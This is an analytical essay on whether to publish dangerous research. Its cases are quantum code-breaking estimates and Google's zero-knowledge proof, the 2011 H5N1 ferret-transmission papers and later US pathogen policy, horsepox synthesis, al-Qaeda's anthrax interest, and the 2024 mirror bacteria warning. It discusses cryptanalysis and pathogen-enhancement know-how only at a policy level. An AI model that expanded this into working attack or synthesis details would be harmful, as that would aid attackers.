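In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could reverse the calculations that public-key cryptography relies on. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Shor's algorithm makes these combinations interfere to reveal a repeating pattern, which can be used to find the prime factors of a large number. Its running time grows as a power of the key's length, while the running time of the best known methods for ordinary computers grows much faster. The same approach breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses shorter keys and protects Bitcoin and much web traffic.

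Shor had shown what a quantum computer could do, without giving a design for one. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, say that the threat to encryption helped start the race to build such machines. Most of them work for Alice & Bob, a French company in that race, so they may be inclined to emphasise the threat. But American intelligence agencies did help to fund the field. The NSA was one of the agencies behind an annual review of quantum computing research, where a panel of 18 experts met to work on a roadmap.

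The panel wrote it for the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which paid for research on behalf of those agencies. The first version came out in December 2002, and the second was ARDA's *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004). At the time, most groups were still trying to control a single qubit. The panel set two goals:

- By 2007, researchers should control qubits and correct their errors well enough to judge whether larger machines were possible.
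- By 2012, they should have several kinds of test machine, too complex for ordinary computers to simulate.

The panel did not include a code-breaking machine among its goals, though it mentioned in the roadmap that factoring would undermine nearly all public encryption. It called the 2012 goal a desired outcome, not a prediction. In the second version, the panel wrote that setting targets and dates had "focused attention and inspired debate". It considered a faster timetable but rejected it because concentrating on a few approaches too early might deprive better ones of resources.

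The roadmap affected funding. In its 2004 call for proposals, *Experimental and Theoretical Development of Quantum Computers*, the Army Research Office told applicants to link their milestones clearly to ARDA's roadmap. The largest projects could expect $500,000 to $1 million a year for four years, but a team that missed its second-year milestones would lose all funding except money for students. The call also offered fellowships for American graduate students, who would forfeit them if they left quantum computing.

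This is much better evidence of effects on funding and recruiting than exists for the brain emulation roadmap. But the Army and ARDA had already issued calls for quantum research, and ARDA had commissioned the roadmap. The document therefore steered money that the agencies had already decided to spend, as the chip roadmaps did. It also can't have made anyone keep to its dates, since Google announced the first machine that it said could do what ordinary computers could not in 2019, seven years after the target.

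### How the estimates fell

Later researchers worked out in much more detail what a code-breaking machine would need. Their papers are feasibility roadmaps in the strict sense, with a design, a parts count and a running time. The usual target is RSA-2048, which uses a 2,048-bit key. Because qubits are error-prone, a machine has to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one, and this overhead accounts for most of the resources it needs.

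Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that the task would require 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025) cut that estimate by a factor of 20 in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*. The newest estimate for similar hardware is in Sharma and Lau's *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026). Other researchers have reached much lower numbers by assuming different hardware, including Webster and colleagues in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026).

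| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting grid |
| Webster and colleagues, by March 2026 | 98,000 | 1 month | Long-range links between qubits |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | "Cat" qubits, which resist one type of error |
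| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | Superconducting grid |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | 3.2 million | 16 hours | Superconducting grid |

Comparing designs by qubit count alone exaggerates the progress, because some designs use fewer qubits but run for longer. Multiplying qubits by days of running time gives a fairer comparison. The 2019 design needs about 6.7 million qubit-days, and Sharma and Lau's faster design needs about 2.1 million, roughly a third as many. Still, a machine with fewer qubits is probably easier to build, even if it takes longer to break a key.

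The cat-qubit design needs only about 71,000 qubit-days, but it assumes that one type of error happens about once a century, far less often than anyone has measured. If that error happened about once an hour, the machine would need around 45,000 qubits.

Publication clearly sped up this design work. Gidney's 2025 paper built on arithmetic that three French researchers had published, and Sharma and Lau started from Gidney's circuits. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a search guided by language models that cut the number of resource-intensive operations called Toffoli gates to under a billion, compared with 6.5 billion in Gidney's design. There is less evidence that the papers have sped up the building of machines. A design that needs fewer resources makes a code-breaker easier to fund, but companies also want quantum computers for chemistry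 and drug discovery.

### What defenders did with the estimates

Defenders can replace the vulnerable systems with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on calculations that no known quantum algorithm reverses efficiently. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for proposals in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. Shor's algorithm, rather than the latest estimates, must have prompted that work, because it began when the machines described in published estimates were still enormous.

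The estimates matter more for deadlines. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a NIST draft would discourage the common public-key systems after 2030 and ban them after 2035, while federal guidance sets 2031 for digital signatures in sensitive government systems. Google has chosen 2029 for its own move away from these systems. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) links that date to continuing progress towards a code-breaking quantum computer.

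These readers have used the public estimates well before any attacker could, since an attacker also needs a powerful enough quantum computer. But their lead may be short. Long and colleagues cite one forecast that someone could break a standard elliptic-curve key between 2027 and 2033, a period that overlaps with the official deadlines. A spy can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so information that must stay secret for years needs protection before such a computer exists.

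### Google's proof without the method

In March 2026, Google researchers and their co-authors reported an attack on elliptic-curve keys that needs far fewer computing resources than earlier ones, but they withheld the circuits (the sequences of quantum operations) that made it possible. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key in minutes. They argued that defenders need to know what resources an attack requires, while details of the circuits would mostly help attackers. Google consulted the US government and, in Babbush and Neven's words, wanted readers to check the result "without providing a roadmap for bad actors".

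The team published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains the idea with a program that adds two hidden numbers. A reader can confirm that the program ran correctly and produced 5 but cannot tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

In Google's case, the hidden input was the circuit for the most expensive step of the attack. A public program ran the circuit on 9,024 inputs, checked the answers and counted the qubits and operations. The inputs were derived from a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so the researchers could not just choose easy ones. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have about one chance in 8,300 of passing every test. Someone could keep making trivial changes to a faulty circuit until its fingerprint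 produced inputs it handled correctly, but Shor's algorithm works even if this step occasionally fails. Readers can use published methods to calculate the resources needed for the whole attack from those needed for this step.

The proof is only as reliable as the program that does the checking. Within weeks, the security company Trail of Bits found bugs in that program and used them to forge a proof of an impossible circuit with no Toffoli gates. Google's original checking software accepted the forgery. Google has since fixed the bugs and says they do not affect the scientific result.

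The secret came out two months after the announcement, when *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented circuits that used about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and at least 6.5% fewer Toffoli gates. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that Google's earlier papers on an unrelated algorithm had already revealed the main trick, so a careful reader could work out the rest.

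Gidney, who had found the improvement and agreed to withhold it, now thinks that was a mistake and that "we should just publish openly." He argues that announcing a secret draws people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can help them find it. A violent attacker also learns from the announcement whom to threaten.

The recruiting effect he describes occurred. The announcement led to an open contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, improved circuits for the same step. Circuits were scored by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of Toffoli gates, where lower is better, and by late July the best score was less than half of Google's. The contest rules made the task easier than a real attack, but a version adapted for real use scored about a third lower than Google's. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both the Google paper and the paper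 on the contest, so the people who withheld the circuits were not all opposed to open work on them.

Gidney had found the better method about a year before Schrottenloher's paper and kept quiet for most of that time. This may have given defenders several more months. Announcing the result with a proof probably gave them almost everything they needed, but it also encouraged others to look for the method, and they found it far too quickly for anyone to replace their encryption.

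### Embargoes that depend on repairs

Google's team modelled its decision on how security researchers handle software flaws. In *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and publishes the details after the maker has had time to repair it. Babbush and colleagues describe this as a compromise between people who wanted to publish nothing and people who wanted to publish everything at once. Major security groups have adopted versions of it, and an international standard includes one. Some versions set strict deadlines, because a maker under no pressure may never repair the flaw. Trail of Bits says that current practice also gives users 30 days to install a repair before the full details are published.

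An embargo therefore helps only if defenders fix the flaw before attackers find it. Software embargoes usually last a few months, but replacing the world's encryption will take years, and some of it may be impossible to replace. Babbush and colleagues estimate that as many as 2.3 million bitcoins are in vulnerable accounts that appear abandoned. The owners may be dead or have lost their keys, and nobody else can move the coins to a safer system without changing Bitcoin's rules.

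Ordinary software came under similar strain in 2026, as AI tools found flaws faster than maintainers repaired them. If a project can repair 10 flaws a week but receives 30 reports, its queue grows by 20 a week, and in less than seven weeks a new report will wait longer than a typical 90-day embargo. Maintainers can repair the most dangerous flaws first, but the rest will either become public without a repair or stay secret for longer. Longer secrecy is less useful than it was, because an attacker with a similar AI tool may find the same flaw without seeing the report.

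## The H5N1 influenza papers and the dispute over gain-of-function research

Biologists faced a similar decision in 2011, about a result that, unlike a software flaw, could not be fixed with an update. Two research groups had changed H5N1, a type of bird flu, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led the group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both studies. Experiments like these, which give an organism new or stronger abilities, are called gain-of-function research.

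People rarely caught H5N1, but it seemed to kill most of those who did. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes figures of 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal, a death rate of 59%. The virologist Peter Palese thought this rate was too high, because health officials were counting only people ill enough to go to hospital. If they missed nine mild cases for every one they confirmed, the true rate would be about 6%, which would still be catastrophic in a virus that spread as easily as ordinary flu.

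### The biosecurity board changes its mind

Fouchier announced his result in September 2011 at a flu conference in Malta, months before either paper came out. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the experiment "stupid" and the result "very bad news". The press eagerly covered the announcement, so the public could already learn that the goal was reachable when officials began to discuss what to withhold.

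The groups submitted their papers to Science and Nature, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed them. The board advises the US government on legitimate research that people could misuse. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that neither paper should appear in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board wanted the public to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain, but it asked the authors to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In Bostrom's terms, it was willing to release the idea but not the data.

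The board was mainly worried about a deliberate attack. *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports that it also feared that publishing the full details would lead well-meaning scientists at other laboratories to take up the research, which would raise the chance of a virus escaping by accident.

The board's advice was not binding, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the journals delayed publication. They had agreed in principle to remove the details if the government found a way to share them with people who had a legitimate need. Nobody had built such a system by the time the papers came out.

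In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that their statement defended the work's safety and importance but also acknowledged the intense public debate. The moratorium lasted a year.

At a World Health Organization meeting on the two studies that February, participants favoured publishing them in full. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that Kawaoka and Fouchier presented data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild. Kawaoka said the data had clarified the threat but would not give details. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the US board, was reportedly "disappointed" with the outcome.

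The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that its members voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further clarifications. The Dutch government used the same kind of law that Meyer had cited against American cryptographers to make Fouchier get an export licence before sending his revised paper to Science. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

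According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the journals had planned to publish shortened versions in March, so the dispute delayed the papers by only two or three months. It also gave them worldwide publicity, much as the Thatcher government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher* did for that book.

### Why the board split

The 12 members in the majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm soon. They did not believe that the altered viruses were both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They said they would want to reconsider if a paper explained how to make a virus that was both.

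The majority also expected publication to help health officials look for worrying changes in viruses from birds, pigs and people, and use what they found to choose vaccine strains. Preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information, and the majority feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be keeping useful results to itself.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses appeared to be both airborne and as lethal as the original strain, so his paper could help someone cause harm in the near term. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper, because his group had worked with milder strains. They also doubted the benefits. Wild viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones, in which case watching for the laboratory changes could distract people from more important changes. Even if the laboratory changes were the right ones to look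 for, the dissenters thought surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

Much of the disagreement was therefore about how dangerous one group's viruses were, which is a factual question. All 18 members had read the same manuscript and heard from its authors, yet they still disagreed, which is a bad sign for any system that relies on a committee to identify the dangerous details in a paper.

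### Did surveillance use the findings?

NIH said the recommendation to publish was based on the findings' "direct applicability" to surveillance. The H5N1 outbreak in American dairy cattle, which the US Department of Agriculture confirmed in March 2024, was a good test of that applicability. By early 2025 the virus had infected about 70 people in the United States, most of them farm workers, with no known spread from person to person.

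Laboratories made some use of research like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a list of genetic changes to look for in H5N1, and in 2024 it checked viruses from patients for signs of adaptation to mammals. But the notable change it found in the virus from the first infected Texas dairy worker was one that researchers had linked to such adaptation long before 2011. Nobody seems to have measured how often the changes reported in the two papers affected a decision.

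The outbreak's early spread is better evidence for the dissenters. The virus had probably been circulating in cattle for several months before vets investigating a drop in milk production found it. Nobody had been routinely testing cattle for bird flu, and a list of dangerous mutations is useful only if there are samples to check against it. The virus also seems to have spread between cows mainly through milk and milking equipment, not through the air as in the ferret experiments.

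The CDC used a safer method to find out how well the new virus spread. It infected ferrets with an unmodified sample from the Texas worker, so it could study a virus that was already infecting people without creating a new one. The virus passed easily between ferrets in direct contact, but much less easily through the air.

The papers were probably less useful for vaccines than their supporters hoped. Vaccine makers mainly need a strain that resembles the one in circulation, and laboratories find one by testing how antibodies react to it. Knowing how a virus might become airborne can help officials decide which strains to prepare for first, but it doesn't show how to make the vaccine.

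The most valuable finding for defenders was probably that airborne spread between mammals was possible, which was a reason to take H5N1 seriously and keep vaccine stocks. The board's original plan would have made that finding public. There is little evidence that publishing the withheld details would have helped public health much, although some laboratories would have needed them to know which changes to look for.

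### Later research and the risk of misuse

It's hard to tell whether the papers drew more laboratories into the work, as the board had feared. No one appears to have compared grants or the number of research groups before and after 2012. Other researchers have cited both papers heavily, but many of the citing papers are about ethics and regulation.

In 2013, after the H5N1 papers appeared, a team in Harbin, China, reported in Science that it had made flu viruses that spread through the air between guinea pigs. That year Fouchier, Kawaoka and 20 colleagues also announced plans for gain-of-function experiments on H7N9, another bird flu that had begun killing people in China. Neither case is strong evidence that the papers drew new researchers into the field, because the Harbin laboratory was already a leading centre for bird flu research and the H7N9 plan came from people who were in the field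 before the controversy.

Others might also have reached the same result soon without the papers. Two groups had already reached it independently at about the same time, and the board noted that both had used well-known techniques. Publication may have saved later researchers some time, but it probably didn't advance the field by many years.

Research can speed up without anyone using it to cause harm, and no one is publicly known to have used either paper to try to make a weapon. This is only mildly reassuring, since 14 years is a short time to observe a rare event. If the papers created a 1% chance of misuse each year, there would still be an 87% chance of seeing none over those 14 years.

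Faster research can be dangerous even if everyone involved means well, because accidents become more likely as more laboratories handle such viruses. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) describes how the debate had largely shifted over a decade from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety.

### From reviewing papers to restricting research

The board said in 2012 that officials should identify risky projects early rather than when a manuscript is ready for a journal. Since then, American policy has relied mainly on controlling research funding.

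The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, introduced rules for funding some H5N1 experiments in February 2013. An experiment that made the virus transmissible between mammals could get funding only if such a virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the rules. Studying a virus that would probably never arise in nature gives little protection against natural outbreaks, but the virus could still escape from the laboratory and cause an outbreak.

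Three accidents at government laboratories came to light in 2014. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a milder flu sample with H5N1. None involved an enhanced virus, but they made people doubt that even the best-equipped laboratories were safe. Scientists in the Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was essential and could be done safely. It added that weighing risks against benefits is difficult when nobody can predict what an experiment will find.

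In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments likely to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such proposals case by case. It reviewed only four in the next seven years, which surprised people who had helped design the system. Epstein compares this with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the system was missing most of this research.

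The COVID-19 pandemic made the issue much more political. The virus first appeared in Wuhan, China, where a research institute had used NIH money to alter bat coronaviruses. NIH says those experiments could not have produced the pandemic virus. Epstein writes that there is still no definitive evidence whether it came from a laboratory or an animal market. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the pandemic and concern about the Wuhan work prompted a broader federal policy in May 2024.

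Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter controls, gave the new policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old rules but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Epstein thought it was better in most ways but was surprised that it dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June, NIH said it would cancel such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight,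 suspend the rest, and accept no requests for exceptions. In September, the magazine Reason (2025) reported that the 120-day deadline had passed without a replacement policy.

The replacement came in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research with biological agents if the research is meant to produce any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible and changing which species it infects, so the ban would cover both 2011 studies. It also covers mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. If a project might produce one of the outcomes, a new independent body has to confirm that the project falls outside the ban before an agency can fund it.

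The policy does little to control publication beyond suggesting that journals consider stricter review, although its definition of serious harm includes an "information hazard". The ban generally exempts purely computational research and would usually not cover a feasibility study done on paper, since neither involves handling an organism.

Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue detailed guidance to research institutions. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of updates for researchers, still showed that NIH's requirements were pending and that the projects NIH had flagged were paused.

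Comparing the successive restrictions gives a rough idea of how much research they stopped. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, gave the figures for the 2014 pause to The New York Times in 2017. The figures for the 2025 suspensions come from a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

| Measure | What it restricted | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' moratorium, January 2012 to January 2013 | Making H5N1 spread better between mammals | 39 scientists signed |
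| US funding pause, October 2014 to December 2017 | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | 21 projects, 10 of which NIH later exempted |
| Health department review, from December 2017 | Creating or using enhanced pandemic pathogens | 4 proposals: 2 approved with changes, 1 partly funded, 1 rejected |
| Suspensions under the May 2025 order | Possible "dangerous gain-of-function" research | 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis |

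The most recent suspensions reached well beyond experiments like Fouchier's to include research on tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that even Lipsitch thinks the 2026 policy could prove anything from "too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of banning research that helps detect and treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

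These figures include only stopped projects, not scientists who left the field or never applied for funding, so the full chilling effect could be much larger. The two papers may therefore have slowed gain-of-function research in the United States more than they sped it up anywhere. But not all of the slowdown is due to them, since the 2014 pause followed the laboratory accidents and the 2025 order came after a pandemic that many people blamed on a laboratory.

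### Horsepox and the value of proof

In January 2018 the virologist David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in PLOS ONE that they had made a live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not known to make people seriously ill, but it is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before vaccination eliminated it. The worry was that someone could recreate smallpox the same way.

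Most experts already thought this was possible. Other scientists had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and advisers to the World Health Organization had concluded by 2015 that someone could recreate smallpox. Evans argued that people had to accept this and plan for it, and that a demonstration would end the debate. The company that paid for the research also wanted a new smallpox vaccine. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity researcher at George Mason University, thought the benefits were too small to justify the risk, partly because safer smallpox vaccines already existed.

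A demonstration can be persuasive even if it tells experts nothing new. Officials who would ignore a theoretical warning may pay for defences once someone has actually made a virus, but the demonstration may also convince a potential attacker who doubted that it would work. The horsepox paper also described a working method and showed how small a team could carry it out. Evans could have made most of his point to officials privately, and he had told a World Health Organization committee about the result in 2016.

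The defensive response to the horsepox paper was slow. One obvious protection is for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order. The US government had recommended this in 2010, long before the paper, but according to Harvard Medical School, it will be July 2027 before federally funded scientists have to buy from suppliers that follow the new national screening policy. The paper may still have given campaigners for screening a good example.

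The 2026 policy also bans federal funding for recreating extinct or eradicated agents if this could seriously harm society. Horsepox itself might not be dangerous enough to qualify, but the policy counts information hazards as harm, so officials could object to what the experiment would teach other people. But the policy would not have stopped the Alberta project, because a private company funded it and it took place in Canada.

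### The al-Qaeda memo

Public warnings can reach attackers even if they contain no technical details. The best-known evidence comes from a computer that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul in 2001 and described in The Atlantic in 2004. Its files included an April 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that his side had learned of these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make.

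There had been plenty of such warnings. In 1997, for example, the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax an attacker would need. Zawahiri did not name a particular speech or article, so nobody can trace his interest to one source. But the memo is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, because in it a reader with harmful intentions explained privately why he had become interested.

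Al-Qaeda then tried to act on the idea by setting up a small laboratory near Kandahar airport. According to the 9/11 Commission, a Malaysian member named Yazid Sufaat spent several months there trying to grow anthrax. There is no public evidence that the group produced a usable weapon before it lost its base in Afghanistan in late 2001. The warnings seem to have interested al-Qaeda's leaders in the idea, but the skills, materials and time they needed were much harder to get.

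One memo doesn't show that public warnings usually help attackers. Zawahiri was trying to persuade a colleague to support the project, so he had reason to suggest that the enemy feared these weapons and that they were easy to make. He was also a trained surgeon and had probably heard of germ warfare before American officials talked about it. Groups can also get the idea elsewhere, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did when it started a biological weapons programme around 1990, years before the American warnings of the late 1990s. Finally, there would be no such memos from groups that heard the warnings and did nothing.

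The programme's failure doesn't prove that warnings are harmless either, because a better-equipped group might have succeeded after reading the same warnings. The most useful lesson is that officials can ask for vaccines and better disease monitoring without telling the public that a weapon is cheap and easy to make, which is the part Zawahiri remembered.

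## The mirror bacteria report of 2024

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that people might one day create "mirror bacteria", which could be catastrophic. Nobody had made such an organism, so the scientists, unlike the flu and horsepox researchers, had no working method to publish or withhold. They had to decide how prominently to announce that mirror bacteria were possible.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves, but life almost always uses just one. For example, DNA has "right-handed" building blocks and proteins have "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would be a cell made entirely of the reversed forms. On its own, it should work exactly like an ordinary bacterium. But immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria both identify their targets largely by the shapes of their molecules.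 A mirror bacterium might escape both and multiply inside people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

Evolution can't produce such a cell, because it would have to reverse all of these molecules at once. Mirror bacteria will exist only if somebody builds them, so a decision not to build them is a complete defence if everyone keeps to it. Flu researchers, by contrast, could argue that nature might make the same virus anyway, so people should study it and prepare.

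### From funding proposal to warning

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a meeting in Virginia in February 2019, where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists suggested daring projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. The participants hoped for new drugs, since the body is slow to break down mirror molecules, and for clues to the origin of life. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, who works on synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California. He also recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room.

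That year the foundation awarded about $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells. China's National Natural Science Foundation and the European Commission also funded work toward them, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). They did so despite earlier warnings. In 1992 a group of chemists had written in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, and in 2010 *Wired* had described how one might cause a disaster. The basic idea of a dangerous mirror organism had been in print for 32 years before the report, and biologists had mostly ignored it.

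In 2019 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had earlier reviewed molecular nanotechnology, began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biological risks, including those from mirror bacteria. Esvelt grew worried, and in February 2022 he took the problem to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the other specialists he asked. By early 2024 a growing group was inviting experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Glass, one of the people they visited, said, "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill."

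The scientists kept the discussion private until they had finished the analysis, then briefed officials before telling the public. Ornes reports that they spoke to the White House, the National Security Agency, American research funders, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore. They reached the Chinese government only indirectly.

### What the scientists concluded

On 12 December 2024, the group published a short article in Science, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), and the 299-page *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024). Researchers in nine countries wrote the article, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI). Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant.

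The technical report is partly a feasibility roadmap, since it examines what stands between today's science and a mirror bacterium. It also addresses whether anyone should build one, which the brain emulation roadmaps do not. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. They wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". Most of them had at first been sceptical of the danger, and they called their analysis "necessarily uncertain".

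The report considered whether safeguards would make the research acceptable. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium that needs a substance found only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and someone else could remove it on purpose. Drugs and resistant crops would protect only some of the species at risk. The benefits looked small compared with the risks, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell.

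The article therefore recommends that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also recommends that funders refuse such projects, and suggests keeping certain essential components off limits. It proposes no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules.

### Why they decided to publish

The technical report briefly explains why its authors released it. They admit that doing so "inevitably draws attention to a potentially destructive scientific development" and that publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat, but give two reasons for making an exception.

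The first is that well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody objected. Researchers had wanted to for years, and public agencies were paying them to start. They could not choose to avoid the danger without knowing about it.

Their second reason is that a warning that persuades legitimate researchers to stop would hinder people who want to cause harm far more than it would help them. The authors estimate that a project would need an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project to succeed within a decade, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and unrestricted access to specialised supplies. A terrorist group has none of these, and could succeed only after legitimate researchers had done most of the work. The authors also argue that this protection will weaken as technology improves, which is a reason to start the discussion while the barrier is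 still high.

This is a better argument for publication than the flu researchers had. Anyone with the right laboratory could have used Fouchier's methods in 2012, and defenders gained little from them. The people who most need the warning about mirror bacteria are also the ones most able to build them, and most have no wish to hurt anyone.

The argument is weaker for governments, which could afford a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project. Most would have little use for a weapon that could kill their own people and crops, but some might start a programme because they feared a rival's. The scientists who signed the Science article also disagree somewhat about the barrier. One of them, the Harvard geneticist George Church, told Harvard Magazine that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work "and run with it", as Zadeh reports in *The Doomsday Organism*.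 Church may have meant only that such a person could make a start, but his remark is still hard to reconcile with the claim that outsiders would get very little they could use.

### The response

The New York Times and The Guardian covered the warning, but it caused no public outcry. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago who had heard about it under embargo, told Zadeh that it was "shocking to me when nobody really noticed it". Even specialists could miss the warning. In October 2025, Zadeh attended a talk on mirror life at a synthetic biology fair in Paris. When the chair polled the audience, most had barely or never heard the term, and about a third had read about the subject extensively.

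Institutions took more notice. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent the creation of mirror life. The Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies held meetings or talks on the subject. The proceedings in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) open with the *Science* article. A bioethics committee at UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other American funders said they would not pay for research aimed at mirror organisms.

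In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could build a mirror organism. The board considers the risks from mirror molecules low and those from self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". It also warned that continued progress could lower the cost of building one and allow a wider range of people to try.

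In November the research organisation RAND released *A Policymaker’s Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), which explains the science to officials who may have to make decisions about it. Matthew Nicotra, one of its authors, had also signed the Science article. According to the guide, mirror life may be 10 to 30 years away, so the expected date has hardly changed since 2024. The same month, Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported a possible way to detect it. That would help defenders, since a health agency can't respond to an infection that its tests miss.

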